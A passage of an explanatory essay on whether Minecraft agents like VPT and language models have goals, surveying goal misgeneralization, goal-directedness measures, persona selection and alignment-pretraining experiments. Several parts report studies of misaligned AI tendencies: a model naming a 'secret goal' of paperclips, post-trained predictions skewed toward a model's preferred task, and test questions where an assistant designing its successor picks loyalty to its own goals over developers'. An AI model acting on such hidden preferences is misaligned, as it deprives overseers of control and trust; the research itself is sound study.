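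Turner argues for caution about any such purpose in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks a reward is best understood as something that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that an agent doesn't come to value reward just because it was trained with it. Its values depend on what was happening in the network when the rewards arrived. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as those that seek the goal or the reward.

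Turner's account can explain the phantom crafting table without supposing that the agent wanted rewards. Some clicks in the recipe book happened to earn a reward without accomplishing the task, so the agent became more likely to make them again. The first reader to comment on the essay was skeptical, and pointed out that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for policies that achieve a lot of reward. That helps predict which policies survive training and explain why the agent came to favor real tables when it could make them, but it doesn't show what those policies aim at. Turner also says that he hasn't analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. VPT raises the same difficulty, because its network had already learned from 70,000 hours of human behavior before training on rewards began.

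The remaining possibility is that the rewards extended a sequence of habitual actions. The foundation model already chopped trees and sometimes turned logs into planks, but it usually wandered off afterward. Rewards could have made each step more likely to follow the one before, with the inventory as the cue. Holding logs would prompt the agent to make planks, holding planks would prompt it to make a table, and holding a stone pickaxe would prompt it to search for iron. Such an agent would need only VPT's six seconds of memory, because its inventory shows its progress. It would make torches without using them and start every game by looking for a tree.

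This explanation assumes the least and fits most of the evidence, so it seems the best starting point. It accounts less well for the agent's returns to crafting tables it had left behind, though a table still in view could also serve as a cue. It also doesn't rule out smaller goals along the way. The agent might make an effort to get wood without having diamonds in mind. In an ordinary game, it always needs wood when it goes looking for trees, so a goal of getting wood and a habit of looking for trees lead to the same behavior unless an experimenter gives it the wood in advance.

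## What the diamond agent does when the game is altered

Jucys and colleagues gave the diamond agent wood in advance. In other games they put a diamond within its reach, or a villager where a tree trunk should be. These tests bear directly on whether the agent has goals, though the researchers call the results "anecdotes" and compare themselves to a behavioral biology lab with a single rat.

### Spare logs and a diamond within reach

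The agent usually walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. Jucys and colleagues gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start of the game. On the first try, it ran around for a bit, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to find trees.

The agent seemed to have thrown away wood to go and get more. The researchers had not yet started recording when this happened, and when they tried to film it, they needed more than 500 games to see it again. In most of the other games, the agent crafted with the logs it had and carried on toward the diamond pickaxe. The two times it threw the logs away may have been accidents. Clicking outside the inventory window drops whatever the player is holding, and an agent that draws its mouse movements at random will sometimes do that. Once the logs were gone, looking for trees made sense,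 although picking the logs up again would have been quicker.

So the agent doesn't look for trees at the start of every game regardless of what it has. This is what you would expect if it wanted wood, but it also fits a chain of habits cued by the inventory, since the researchers only supplied the cue earlier than usual. A more revealing test would give the agent items that rarely occur together, such as iron ingots, sticks and a crafting table but no tools. An agent that wanted diamonds would make an iron pickaxe immediately, while one following its usual sequence would probably make wooden and stone pickaxes first.

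Jucys and colleagues also gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The agent's training rewarded a diamond about 20 times as much as a log. It chose the tree in the first game and the ore in the second. Two games are very weak evidence of its preference, since an agent that chose the tree 90 percent of the time would still choose the tree once and the ore once in 18 percent of such pairs.

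Even a thousand games might not settle the matter, because an agent that wants diamonds can reasonably start with the tree. It needs wood for the sticks and crafting table used to make a diamond pickaxe, and the ore will still be there afterward. In training, delaying a diamond by the 60 actions it takes to chop a log reduced the diamond's value by only about 6 percent. A more informative test would let the agent take only the log or the diamond, or would record whether it comes back for the ore.

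The agent may also have no settled preference. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where several goals were possible. The agents generally pursued a mixture of these goals, and subtle features of the scene seemed to determine which one they chose. The diamond agent's choice might depend on which block is closer to the middle of the screen. Swapping the positions of the tree and the ore over many games would test this.

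### Working with six seconds of memory

When the agent makes a diamond pickaxe, it takes between three and ten minutes. Its memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so by the time it looks for iron, its memory no longer holds the chopping of its first log.

The items at the bottom of the screen show the agent's progress, but Jucys and colleagues found that it copes well when items are in unusual places, including slots visible only when the inventory is open. They infer that the agent also uses its memory of earlier frames.

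To find out which frames matter, the researchers examined the network's 64 attention heads, components that assign a weight to each remembered frame to determine how much information to take from it. The heads always gave a lot of weight to the last three or four frames. They also gave a lot of weight to a few earlier frames, such as those showing a dirt block breaking, a cobblestone block breaking, or the message that appears when a player first makes a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the recent frames show the agent what it is currently doing, while the earlier ones show which stage it has reached. They say this is speculative, and a large weight doesn't show what the network does with the information.

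With its memory reset at every frame, the agent could see only the current frame. It barely reached a tree, slowly chopped a single log and never crafted anything. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but not that the memory contains a purpose. Crafting involves dragging items across a menu, which is hard for an agent that can't tell how it was moving the mouse a moment ago. An empty memory probably also meant during training that a new game had just begun, so the resets may have kept returning the network to the state in which it normally looks for a tree.

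In a milder test, the researchers replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red while the agent was chopping a tree, which wiped its memory once. When the picture came back, the agent's probability of attacking returned to almost 100 percent within a few frames, but its probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. Apparently, seeing a tree is enough to make the agent chop, while its choice of where to look depends more on what it has just seen.

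Some information can last longer than six seconds, because the network's record of each frame also reflects the frames before it. When the researchers inserted a single picture of the inventory into a recorded game, it still affected the agent's action probabilities after leaving the 128-frame window, but only by about 0.1 percent. The agent therefore probably doesn't remember a plan from the start of the game, so it has to keep working out what to do from its surroundings and the last few seconds.

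An agent can have a goal without remembering it. Jucys and colleagues compare the diamond agent to Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia who could still play long piano pieces even though his memory lasted only about seven seconds. But a pianist who has practiced a piece for years may need only the last few notes to continue, so Wearing's playing fits a chain of habits at least as well as it fits a goal.

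### A villager in place of a tree trunk

Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent recognized trees partly by their leaves. They first tested villagers who happened to be standing under leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked them but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager in brown clothes, held in place by four invisible blocks. The agent approached this "villager-tree" in most games. In about 30 percent, it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

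In another test, two of these villagers stood at equal distances to the left and right of the agent. Over about 100 games, it went for each roughly half the time. In several games it ran past both toward real trees, and in one it turned around and left.

Jucys and colleagues describe the killings as goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a situation unlike those it was trained in. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes an agent that avoids obstacles but goes to the wrong place, which has the wrong goal, from one that starts hitting obstacles, which has lost a skill. But Jucys and colleagues also say that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If it wants wood and thinks the villager is a tree, it has the intended goal but has misperceived the villager. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation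 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* draws the same distinction for agents in a grid.

Some evidence suggests that the agent misperceived the villager. When the researchers visualized one of the network's image-processing layers, they found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In one game, the agent attacked the villager and then checked its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, but the inventory was empty.

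The researchers also recorded the network's internal activity when it saw a tree and when it saw an empty field. When they added three times the difference between the two to its activity during play, the agent punched the air even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference, the agent didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. Attacking therefore seems to depend on an internal signal that a tree is present, and a brown villager under leaves may trigger the same signal. But the intervention was crude and made the agent lose other abilities.

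However, the network was less certain about attacking the villager than it usually is about attacking a tree. With a real tree directly in front of it, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99 percent. The researchers blocked the attack action whenever its probability was below 99 percent. Under this rule, the agent looked at the villager for a moment and left it alone. It went on to chop a tree, make a wooden pickaxe and pick up its crafting table, but it got stuck when it tried to dig down through the grass.

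The agent may also have had no belief or goal here. It could simply have learned to attack upright brown shapes under leaves, which are nearly always trunks in ordinary games.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the agent misperceived the villager, sharper images or more villagers in the training data should help, and if its goal was to get wood, it should also give up when no log appears. If it had learned the goal of attacking things that look like trunks, sharper images wouldn't help, because it would attack them even when it recognized what they were. If it had learned only a pattern, it would need training in situations where attacking brown shapes under leaves didn't produce wood.

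How long the agent keeps punching could help distinguish these explanations. In one recorded game, it punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs above. A log takes about three seconds to break, so the agent moved on at about the time an agent expecting wood would have noticed that something was wrong. The games in which the villager died are harder to explain this way. A Minecraft creature can't normally be hurt again for half a second after a blow, so killing the villager with 20 punches takes nearly ten seconds. An agent checking for wood should have stopped well before that.

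The term *goal misgeneralization* applies only if the agent competently brought about an unintended outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how researchers can check this. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The mouse can reach at most three chests in the test levels, so if it is carrying more than three keys, it probably overvalues collecting them. The researchers also check that their agents still play competently where the intended and unintended goals agree. It is hard to name such an unintended outcome for the diamond agent. It wasn't trying to kill villagers in general, since it lost interest when they ran away, and it got no wood from them. A mistake in perception or a learned pattern therefore seems a better explanation than a wrong goal.

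Researchers could investigate this with linear probes like those Jiao and colleagues used on the chess network. If a probe could distinguish villagers from tree trunks while the agent was attacking a villager, the network would have the information it needed but not be using it, which would be evidence for a learned pattern.

Jucys and colleagues also briefly tested STEVE-1, a version of VPT trained further to follow short instructions. When they placed it in a village and told it to chop trees, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses often contain logs and planks, so this could have been a way of getting wood, unlike the attack on the villager. STEVE-1 may have learned to treat "chop trees" as an instruction to break wooden things.

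### Looking for the cause inside the network

In *Mining the diamond miner*, Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to find the parts of VPT that control its attacks. They replaced the output of each attention head with its average value, one head at a time. Disabling one head in the first layer greatly changed how strongly the network favored attacking over other actions. But Jucys and colleagues report that disabling it did not affect how well the agent completed its task.

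Jucys and colleagues made smaller changes. Each of the 64 heads produces 128 numbers, and the researchers set these to zero one at a time as the network processed each frame of a 15-second recording of the agent attacking a villager. In the frame they show in detail, the most influential numbers in the first layer came from the head that Joseph and colleagues had identified. But zeroing a single number had much effect only when the agent was undecided about whether to attack.

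These experiments show that the decision to attack doesn't depend on any one of these components. That leaves open whether the agent attacks in order to get wood, because a strong habit and a strong goal could both involve many parts of the network. The researchers also didn't test what happens when several parts fail together.

The tests also don't show where the behavior came from. Either the web videos or the later rewards for logs could have taught the agent to attack brown shapes under leaves. Jucys and colleagues tested only the diamond agent, not the foundation model or the early-game model. If the early-game model attacked the villager as often once it had approached, that would suggest the behavior came from cloning. If it rarely attacked, the rewards would be the more likely cause.

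The 30 percent figure may also be a poor guide to other agents trained in the same way. In 2026, *MultiSTEVE-1s* used STEVE-1's training procedure to produce 140 versions of VPT, with the same settings but different random choices during training. The agents were similarly capable at ordinary tasks, but in one version of the villager test, one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent.

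Some training runs began with networks that differed only in the last binary digit of one number. The agents they produced behaved almost as differently from one another as agents whose starting weights and training data had been completely shuffled. All 140 agents had learned from the same human play through VPT, but this didn't determine how they would treat a villager under leaves. The behavior seems to be at least partly an accident of training, and it can change without much effect on ordinary play.

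### Measuring goal-directedness from behavior

A formal measure could replace some of these judgments about whether behavior looks purposeful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

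Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The goal is described by a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Since the mouse might be pursuing the cheese imperfectly, the measure considers a range of possible levels of competence. For a single choice, it predicts each action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(s, b))

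Here U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum covers every available action b. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more often. Among all behaviors with a given average utility, this formula gives the most random one, so using it requires no assumptions about the mouse beyond that average.

The score is the improvement in prediction at the best value of β:

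max_β E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

E is the average over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, and n is the number of available actions. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best β is log 2, about 0.69. The average log probability of its actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. For a longer task, the calculation includes later consequences and sums the improvement over all the agent's choices.

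The score depends only on the goal being tested, the environment and the probabilities of the agent's actions. A perfect clone has the same action probabilities as its teacher, so it plays the same games equally often and gets the same score for every goal. This would be true even if the clone had learned only a collection of action patterns.

A clone trained on many individuals matches their average behavior, so it may score lower on goal-directedness than any one of them. Suppose half the mice in a set of recordings always go to the cheese and the other half always avoid it. Each mouse scores 0.69, because consistently avoiding the cheese counts as much as consistently seeking it. A clone with no information about which kind of mouse it is copying goes to the cheese half the time and scores zero. A clone of Minecraft players with many different purposes could score low for the same reason.

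The measure also can't easily separate an agent's final goal from the steps toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, the agent must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Researchers therefore don't need to follow an agent for years to find evidence of a long-term goal. But a high score for obtaining wood wouldn't show whether the agent wanted the wood for its own sake or to make a diamond pickaxe.

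The score also depends on what is measured. An agent that attacks a villager under leaves could score high for damaging whatever is under the leaves and near zero for obtaining logs. The measure can't show which description is right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes the definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say a score is best understood as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

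So far they have tested the measure only on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent's score for the intended goal fell as they made the goal area larger, because reaching it became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. They note that the calculation may be impractical in complicated environments. The score also covers only situations the agent normally reaches, and the researchers suggest that observing its behavior after interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. An agent that copies its teacher perfectly in ordinary games could then score differently from the teacher in altered ones.

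### Tests on other game agents

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder. In one game, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. If an agent does worse after a change like this, it can't be because the game got harder.

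One study tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse overall than on the original games. In the same study, 128 people each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version, and they adapted far better than the agents did. By this standard, the diamond agent did well when it received free logs, since it usually used them.

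In the table-tennis game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. Agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, so they play worse if the opponent stands still while the ball is coming toward the agent. These agents learned from rewards, not by copying people. The diamond agent's attacks on villagers therefore needn't come from imitation, because training on rewards alone can also teach an agent to rely on misleading cues.

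The Pong result also shows that maps of a network's attention can mislead researchers. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that the agents were following the ball. Researchers discovered the agents' reliance on the opponent only by altering the game. Jucys and colleagues made similar maps for the diamond agent and found that it focused slightly more on a real tree than on the villager-tree when both were present, but this doesn't show that the agent could tell them apart.

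*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to redirect an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers used probes to look for internal representations of the things the agent needed along the way, then altered those representations to try to change what it pursued, with little success. Kobayashi and colleagues had redirected their cloned networks by adjusting the networks' internal activity, but those networks had learned from demonstrators who pursued different subgoals, and so needed a way to switch between them. An agent that always collects the same rewards may have no such switch. The Craftax researchers did find small groups of weights that determined which rewards the agent maximized, and could change its behavior by retraining those weights.

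Other researchers are making altered-game tests larger and more systematic. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether an agent's training predicts what it will pursue. A similar comparison in Minecraft could include agents trained on human play alone, on rewards alone, and on both. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents in games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict what players expect from other games. The agents play each game repeatedly, and its visible details change but the underlying rule doesn't, so repeating familiar moves won't be enough.

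The Gemini agents that finished Minecraft in 2026 had explicit instructions to observe their surroundings before acting and verify the result afterward, as Faldor and colleagues describe. The diamond agent also checked its inventory after attacking the villager, but it normally did that after attacking a tree.

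## What language models take over from the people who wrote their training text

A language model starts out as a clone too. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next token and π is the probability the network gave it. VPT's training used the same formula to predict keypresses and mouse movements from video frames. Text is simpler in one respect, because the words on the page are the writer's actions and nobody has to work them out from a video. In both cases, the formula doesn't include results, so a letter that got its writer a job has no more weight in training than one that didn't.

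The training documents come from many people who wanted different things, so the best prediction is again a mixture of what different writers would write next, weighted by how likely each writer is given the text so far. A language model may therefore have learned only patterns of words, or how to infer what a writer wants, or some of the writers' goals.

### Inferring what a writer believes and wants

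In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that text predictors sometimes infer what the author of a passage believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences shape the text they generate. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote which.

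The network learned to distinguish the types of author. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type of author, it produced that type's statements 89 percent of the time. Without this intervention, it wrote like each type in about a third of its articles, so it had no settled beliefs of its own about the imaginary world.

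The evidence from real text is less clear. In an experiment Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single number in the network's internal activity could distinguish positive from negative movie reviews with 92 percent accuracy. Holding that number at its highest or lowest value made the network write favorable or hostile reviews. But favorable and hostile reviews use different words, so the network could have learned the distinction without learning much about what reviewers want.

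Andreas's best example of a goal comes from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully. This rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained any of the answers, so the model evidently had some correct answers that it didn't give by default, much as the chess network Maia-2 could represent a good move and still predict a blunder. Larger models did worse than smaller ones with the ordinary prompt, as expected if they were better at predicting people's misconceptions.

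Andreas doesn't claim that these inferences are complete or reliable. He says the experiments show narrow slices of beliefs and desires that are useful for particular tasks, and even the professor's answers were wrong 42 percent of the time.

### Simulating people without sharing their goals

Some researchers describe a pretrained language model as a simulator. In this account, the network is like a set of physical laws, and the people and characters in its text are like things that happen under those laws. Physics allows both a bank robbery and an arrest without favoring the robber or the police. Similarly, a network can write speeches for a general and a pacifist equally well.

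The main argument for this view is that pretraining has no direct way to favor a network that steers events toward some outcome, even one as modest as making text easier to predict. The network predicts tokens in documents that already exist, and its predictions don't affect which document comes next. The same argument applies to VPT's foundation model, which never controlled a game during behavioral cloning.

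*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to chatbots. A chatbot draws on characters and plots from the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text, and the conversation determines which ones. If a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the chatbot may play the rejected lover. The opening description of its character is necessarily brief, so later exchanges can extend or replace it.

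*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* objects that the separation between predicting and acting breaks down over successive generations of models. Suppose a chatbot finds an especially good way of explaining a formula. People learn it and use it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those, which reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Repeated often enough, this could favor computations that are good at changing what people write. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is. VPT avoided this feedback loop because its training videos showed people playing.

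### Selecting one character as the assistant

A pretrained network may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant, a stage known as post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many personas, which are consistent sets of traits and values, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They argue that it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as it does with a character in a novel, even if the network itself wants nothing.

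Some of the evidence comes from human traits that developers had no obvious reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Runaway paperclip production is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The model had evidently picked up the idea from its training text. But the opening line said there was a secret goal, so a text predictor had to name one, and nothing suggests that the model acted to get more paperclips.

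One group of skeptics of the persona account thinks language models are shallow pattern-matchers and can point to some strange mistakes. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but if any lapse can be explained this way, no lapse can be evidence against the persona account. A learned habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions explains this mistake more directly.

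The second kind of skeptic thinks the network has goals that don't belong to the Assistant. In the most extreme version of this view, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching personas. If the mechanism learned to keep whichever persona held the user's attention, the whole system would pursue attention even though none of the personas wanted it.

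They are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains, and their observations support different answers. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a programming file and filled in the rest, as a pretrained network might, instead of writing a poem. This counts against the idea that the model is an alien creature following the same plan everywhere.

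In another experiment, a user's message says that the assistant will calculate a dice probability if a coin lands heads and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred.

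A good predictor should give each result of a fair coin flip a 50 percent chance, and the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave about that. Imitating human text had not biased its predictions toward results that led to tasks it might have liked. That bias appeared after post-training, and it affected predictions of the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's preferences may influence everything the network writes, but the result is also consistent with the network having acquired preferences of its own.

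### Character traits early in pretraining

If post-training selects from existing personas, traces of those personas should be present before post-training starts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved during pretraining. The four traits they studied were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Each version wrote about a character named Alex, whose description either called for the trait or discouraged it. A second model checked that the writing was coherent and matched the description.

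The researchers then subtracted the network's average internal activity in one set of passages from its average in the other, which gave a direction in that activity corresponding to the trait. If adding this direction while the model answers unrelated questions makes its answers more evil, for example, then the direction affects behavior and isn't only correlated with it.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherently. Directions taken from very early versions worked on the finished chat model, so later training had not replaced them with something unrelated. They did keep changing, and the earliest directions scored about 0.3 against those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The traits developed at different speeds,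 and humor had barely emerged by the end.

These results support the claim that post-training uses material from pretraining. They are weaker evidence about the network's own goals, because a network has to represent cruelty to predict what a cruel character will do. The researchers chose the direction and added it themselves, as in the grid experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues.

### Training on different stories about AI

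A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether the model's choices change with it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

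The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of two-option questions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training. The invented documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

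| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect, limited to the situations they covered. The model trained on ordinary text was not far from chance (50 percent) overall, though it may have had firm preferences on individual questions that canceled each other out.

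The model trained on the good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Both had gone through identical post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the stories had a lasting influence on what the model predicted an AI assistant would do. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure a model's tendencies, not its ability to carry anything out. The questions also don't test whether a model that picks the honest option would stay honest when honesty made it harder to do something else.

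Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model one well-defined character from the start. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about 10 percent of the documents they inserted a comment, averaging 53 tokens, in which a single persona responds to the preceding text in the first person and according to a written list of values. The same special marker introduced these comments and, later in post-training, the assistant's replies.

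The researchers tested the finished models on moral dilemmas involving AI that did not appear in training. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than one that had never seen them. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. When the researchers added the comments only in the last stage of pretraining, the model's choices in the dilemmas didn't improve. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, early comments made a difference of only about 2 points.

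The gains on the dilemmas appeared only when the replies used in post-training came from the same persona as the comments. When post-training used ordinary replies to the same questions, the model had apparently learned the character but didn't treat the assistant as that character. In tests on the smaller model, comments written in the third person did little to improve its adherence to the list of values. Both results fit the idea that values learned from text are tied to a particular speaker, and that they affect the model's replies only if it treats its assistant as that speaker.

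In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited one particular article on the list. The model trained with early comments still cited that article 21 percent as often as it did when the examples were included. A comparison model never cited it. This shows that the model kept a specific habit from pretraining, although citing an article isn't the same as being committed to what it requires.

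The two studies reached different results about timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the two models chose the bad option 15.2 and 13.2 percent of the time. The results may differ because these documents directly described what AI systems do in situations like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues inserted comments on ordinary web pages. Their model had to generalize from the values in those comments to an AI's dilemmas, which may take longer to learn. The studies also used different models, tests and amounts of text.

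Neither group repeated its main training runs with different random choices. This matters because the 140 versions of VPT in *MultiSTEVE-1s* differed greatly in how often they attacked villagers, despite having the same training data and settings. The 36-point drop after training on text about well-behaved AI is probably too large to be explained by this kind of variation, especially as the late additions had a similar effect. The disagreement about timing is harder to interpret.

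### What a language model does when it can choose its own goal

Human writing describes many people deciding what to do next, so a language model might have learned to choose goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a potion-making game that 175 people had played. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose any one of six potions to attempt, then guessed its ingredients and their order. Some potions took two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contained clues to others. After the last round, players took a surprise test on every potion, with no extra pay for having learned the recipes.

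People explored, gradually learned the recipes, and then often cycled through the potions as if rehearsing. They made the potion they were attempting in 40 percent of rounds and scored 64 percent on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while choosing their own potions, but did much worse on the test. These two models tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout.

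Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest to human behavior. It chose easy potions about as often as people did, cycled through the potions and got nearly everything right on the test. But its 50 runs varied much less than people did. Runs from every model, including Gemini, typically differed more from the most similar human participant than people differed from their own closest match among the other participants. Asking GPT-5 and Gemini to behave like the human participants made little difference.

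These models were all trained further after pretraining, and much of that training rewards correct answers. A model trained this way might repeat a successful recipe even if the pretrained network would have explored. The most relevant comparison is Centaur, a language model further trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. It learned few of the recipes and switched potions more often than people did. However, most psychology experiments tell participants what to aim for, so Centaur probably had few examples of people choosing their own goals.

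The models date from 2025, but Molinaro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 play the original version on a screen and reached the same conclusions. A language model can evidently know a lot about human goals without choosing goals the way people do.

### What text contains that silent gameplay doesn't

Writers often state their purposes. A cake recipe begins with the name of the cake, and a request for help explains what the person is trying to do. When a purpose appears in the text, predicting it is part of the training task. VPT had to predict that a player would keep chopping a tree, but not why she was chopping it. The version of VPT with captions received some of this information as an extra input, but didn't have to predict it. Stated purposes can be false, and fiction is full of purposes that no real person has, but even a lie is useful for training because the network has to predict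 what the liar will write next.

Text can also describe behavior without demonstrating it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a language model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The invented documents about well-behaved AI probably worked in a similar way. A network trained only on Minecraft video can copy a way of playing only if the video shows somebody playing that way or similarly.

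The language models also have a much longer memory than VPT, whose memory covers only 6.4 seconds. The models that Tice and colleagues trained could take in 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at once for most of pretraining and 16,384 tokens (about 12,000 words) by the end. A purpose stated in the first paragraph of an essay can still influence a prediction many pages later.

A longer memory helps a model stick to a purpose, including one it acquired by chance. Andreas notes that a language model picks up particular beliefs as it samples words, rather than starting a document with them, and then has to stay consistent with what it has written. The same process could turn a cloned Minecraft agent into a toolmaker after it happened to make sticks, but in text the early words remain available for much longer. Andreas also points out that a few thousand words still hold only a small part of what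 a person believes and wants.

Gameplay video has the advantage of recording what people choose to do from moment to moment, including choices they would never think to write about. In the potion game, many people searched for recipes by trying the first ingredient with the second, then with the third, then with the fourth. Few people would write this down, and none of the models did it to the same extent. A model trained to imitate the players' gameplay might have picked up the habit, though perhaps without their interest in learning all the recipes.

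### Giving an agent its goal in words

A language model can also receive a goal as an instruction. VPT gathered more seeds when its caption mentioned seeds, but nobody could clearly get it to build a house by asking. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026 received one paragraph about the game, with an instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means the rules allowed and no strategy for doing so. Hafner and colleagues had to give their labeled clone a list of 25 steps for it to reach diamonds, while the Gemini agents worked out their own steps and divided them up in the game's chat.

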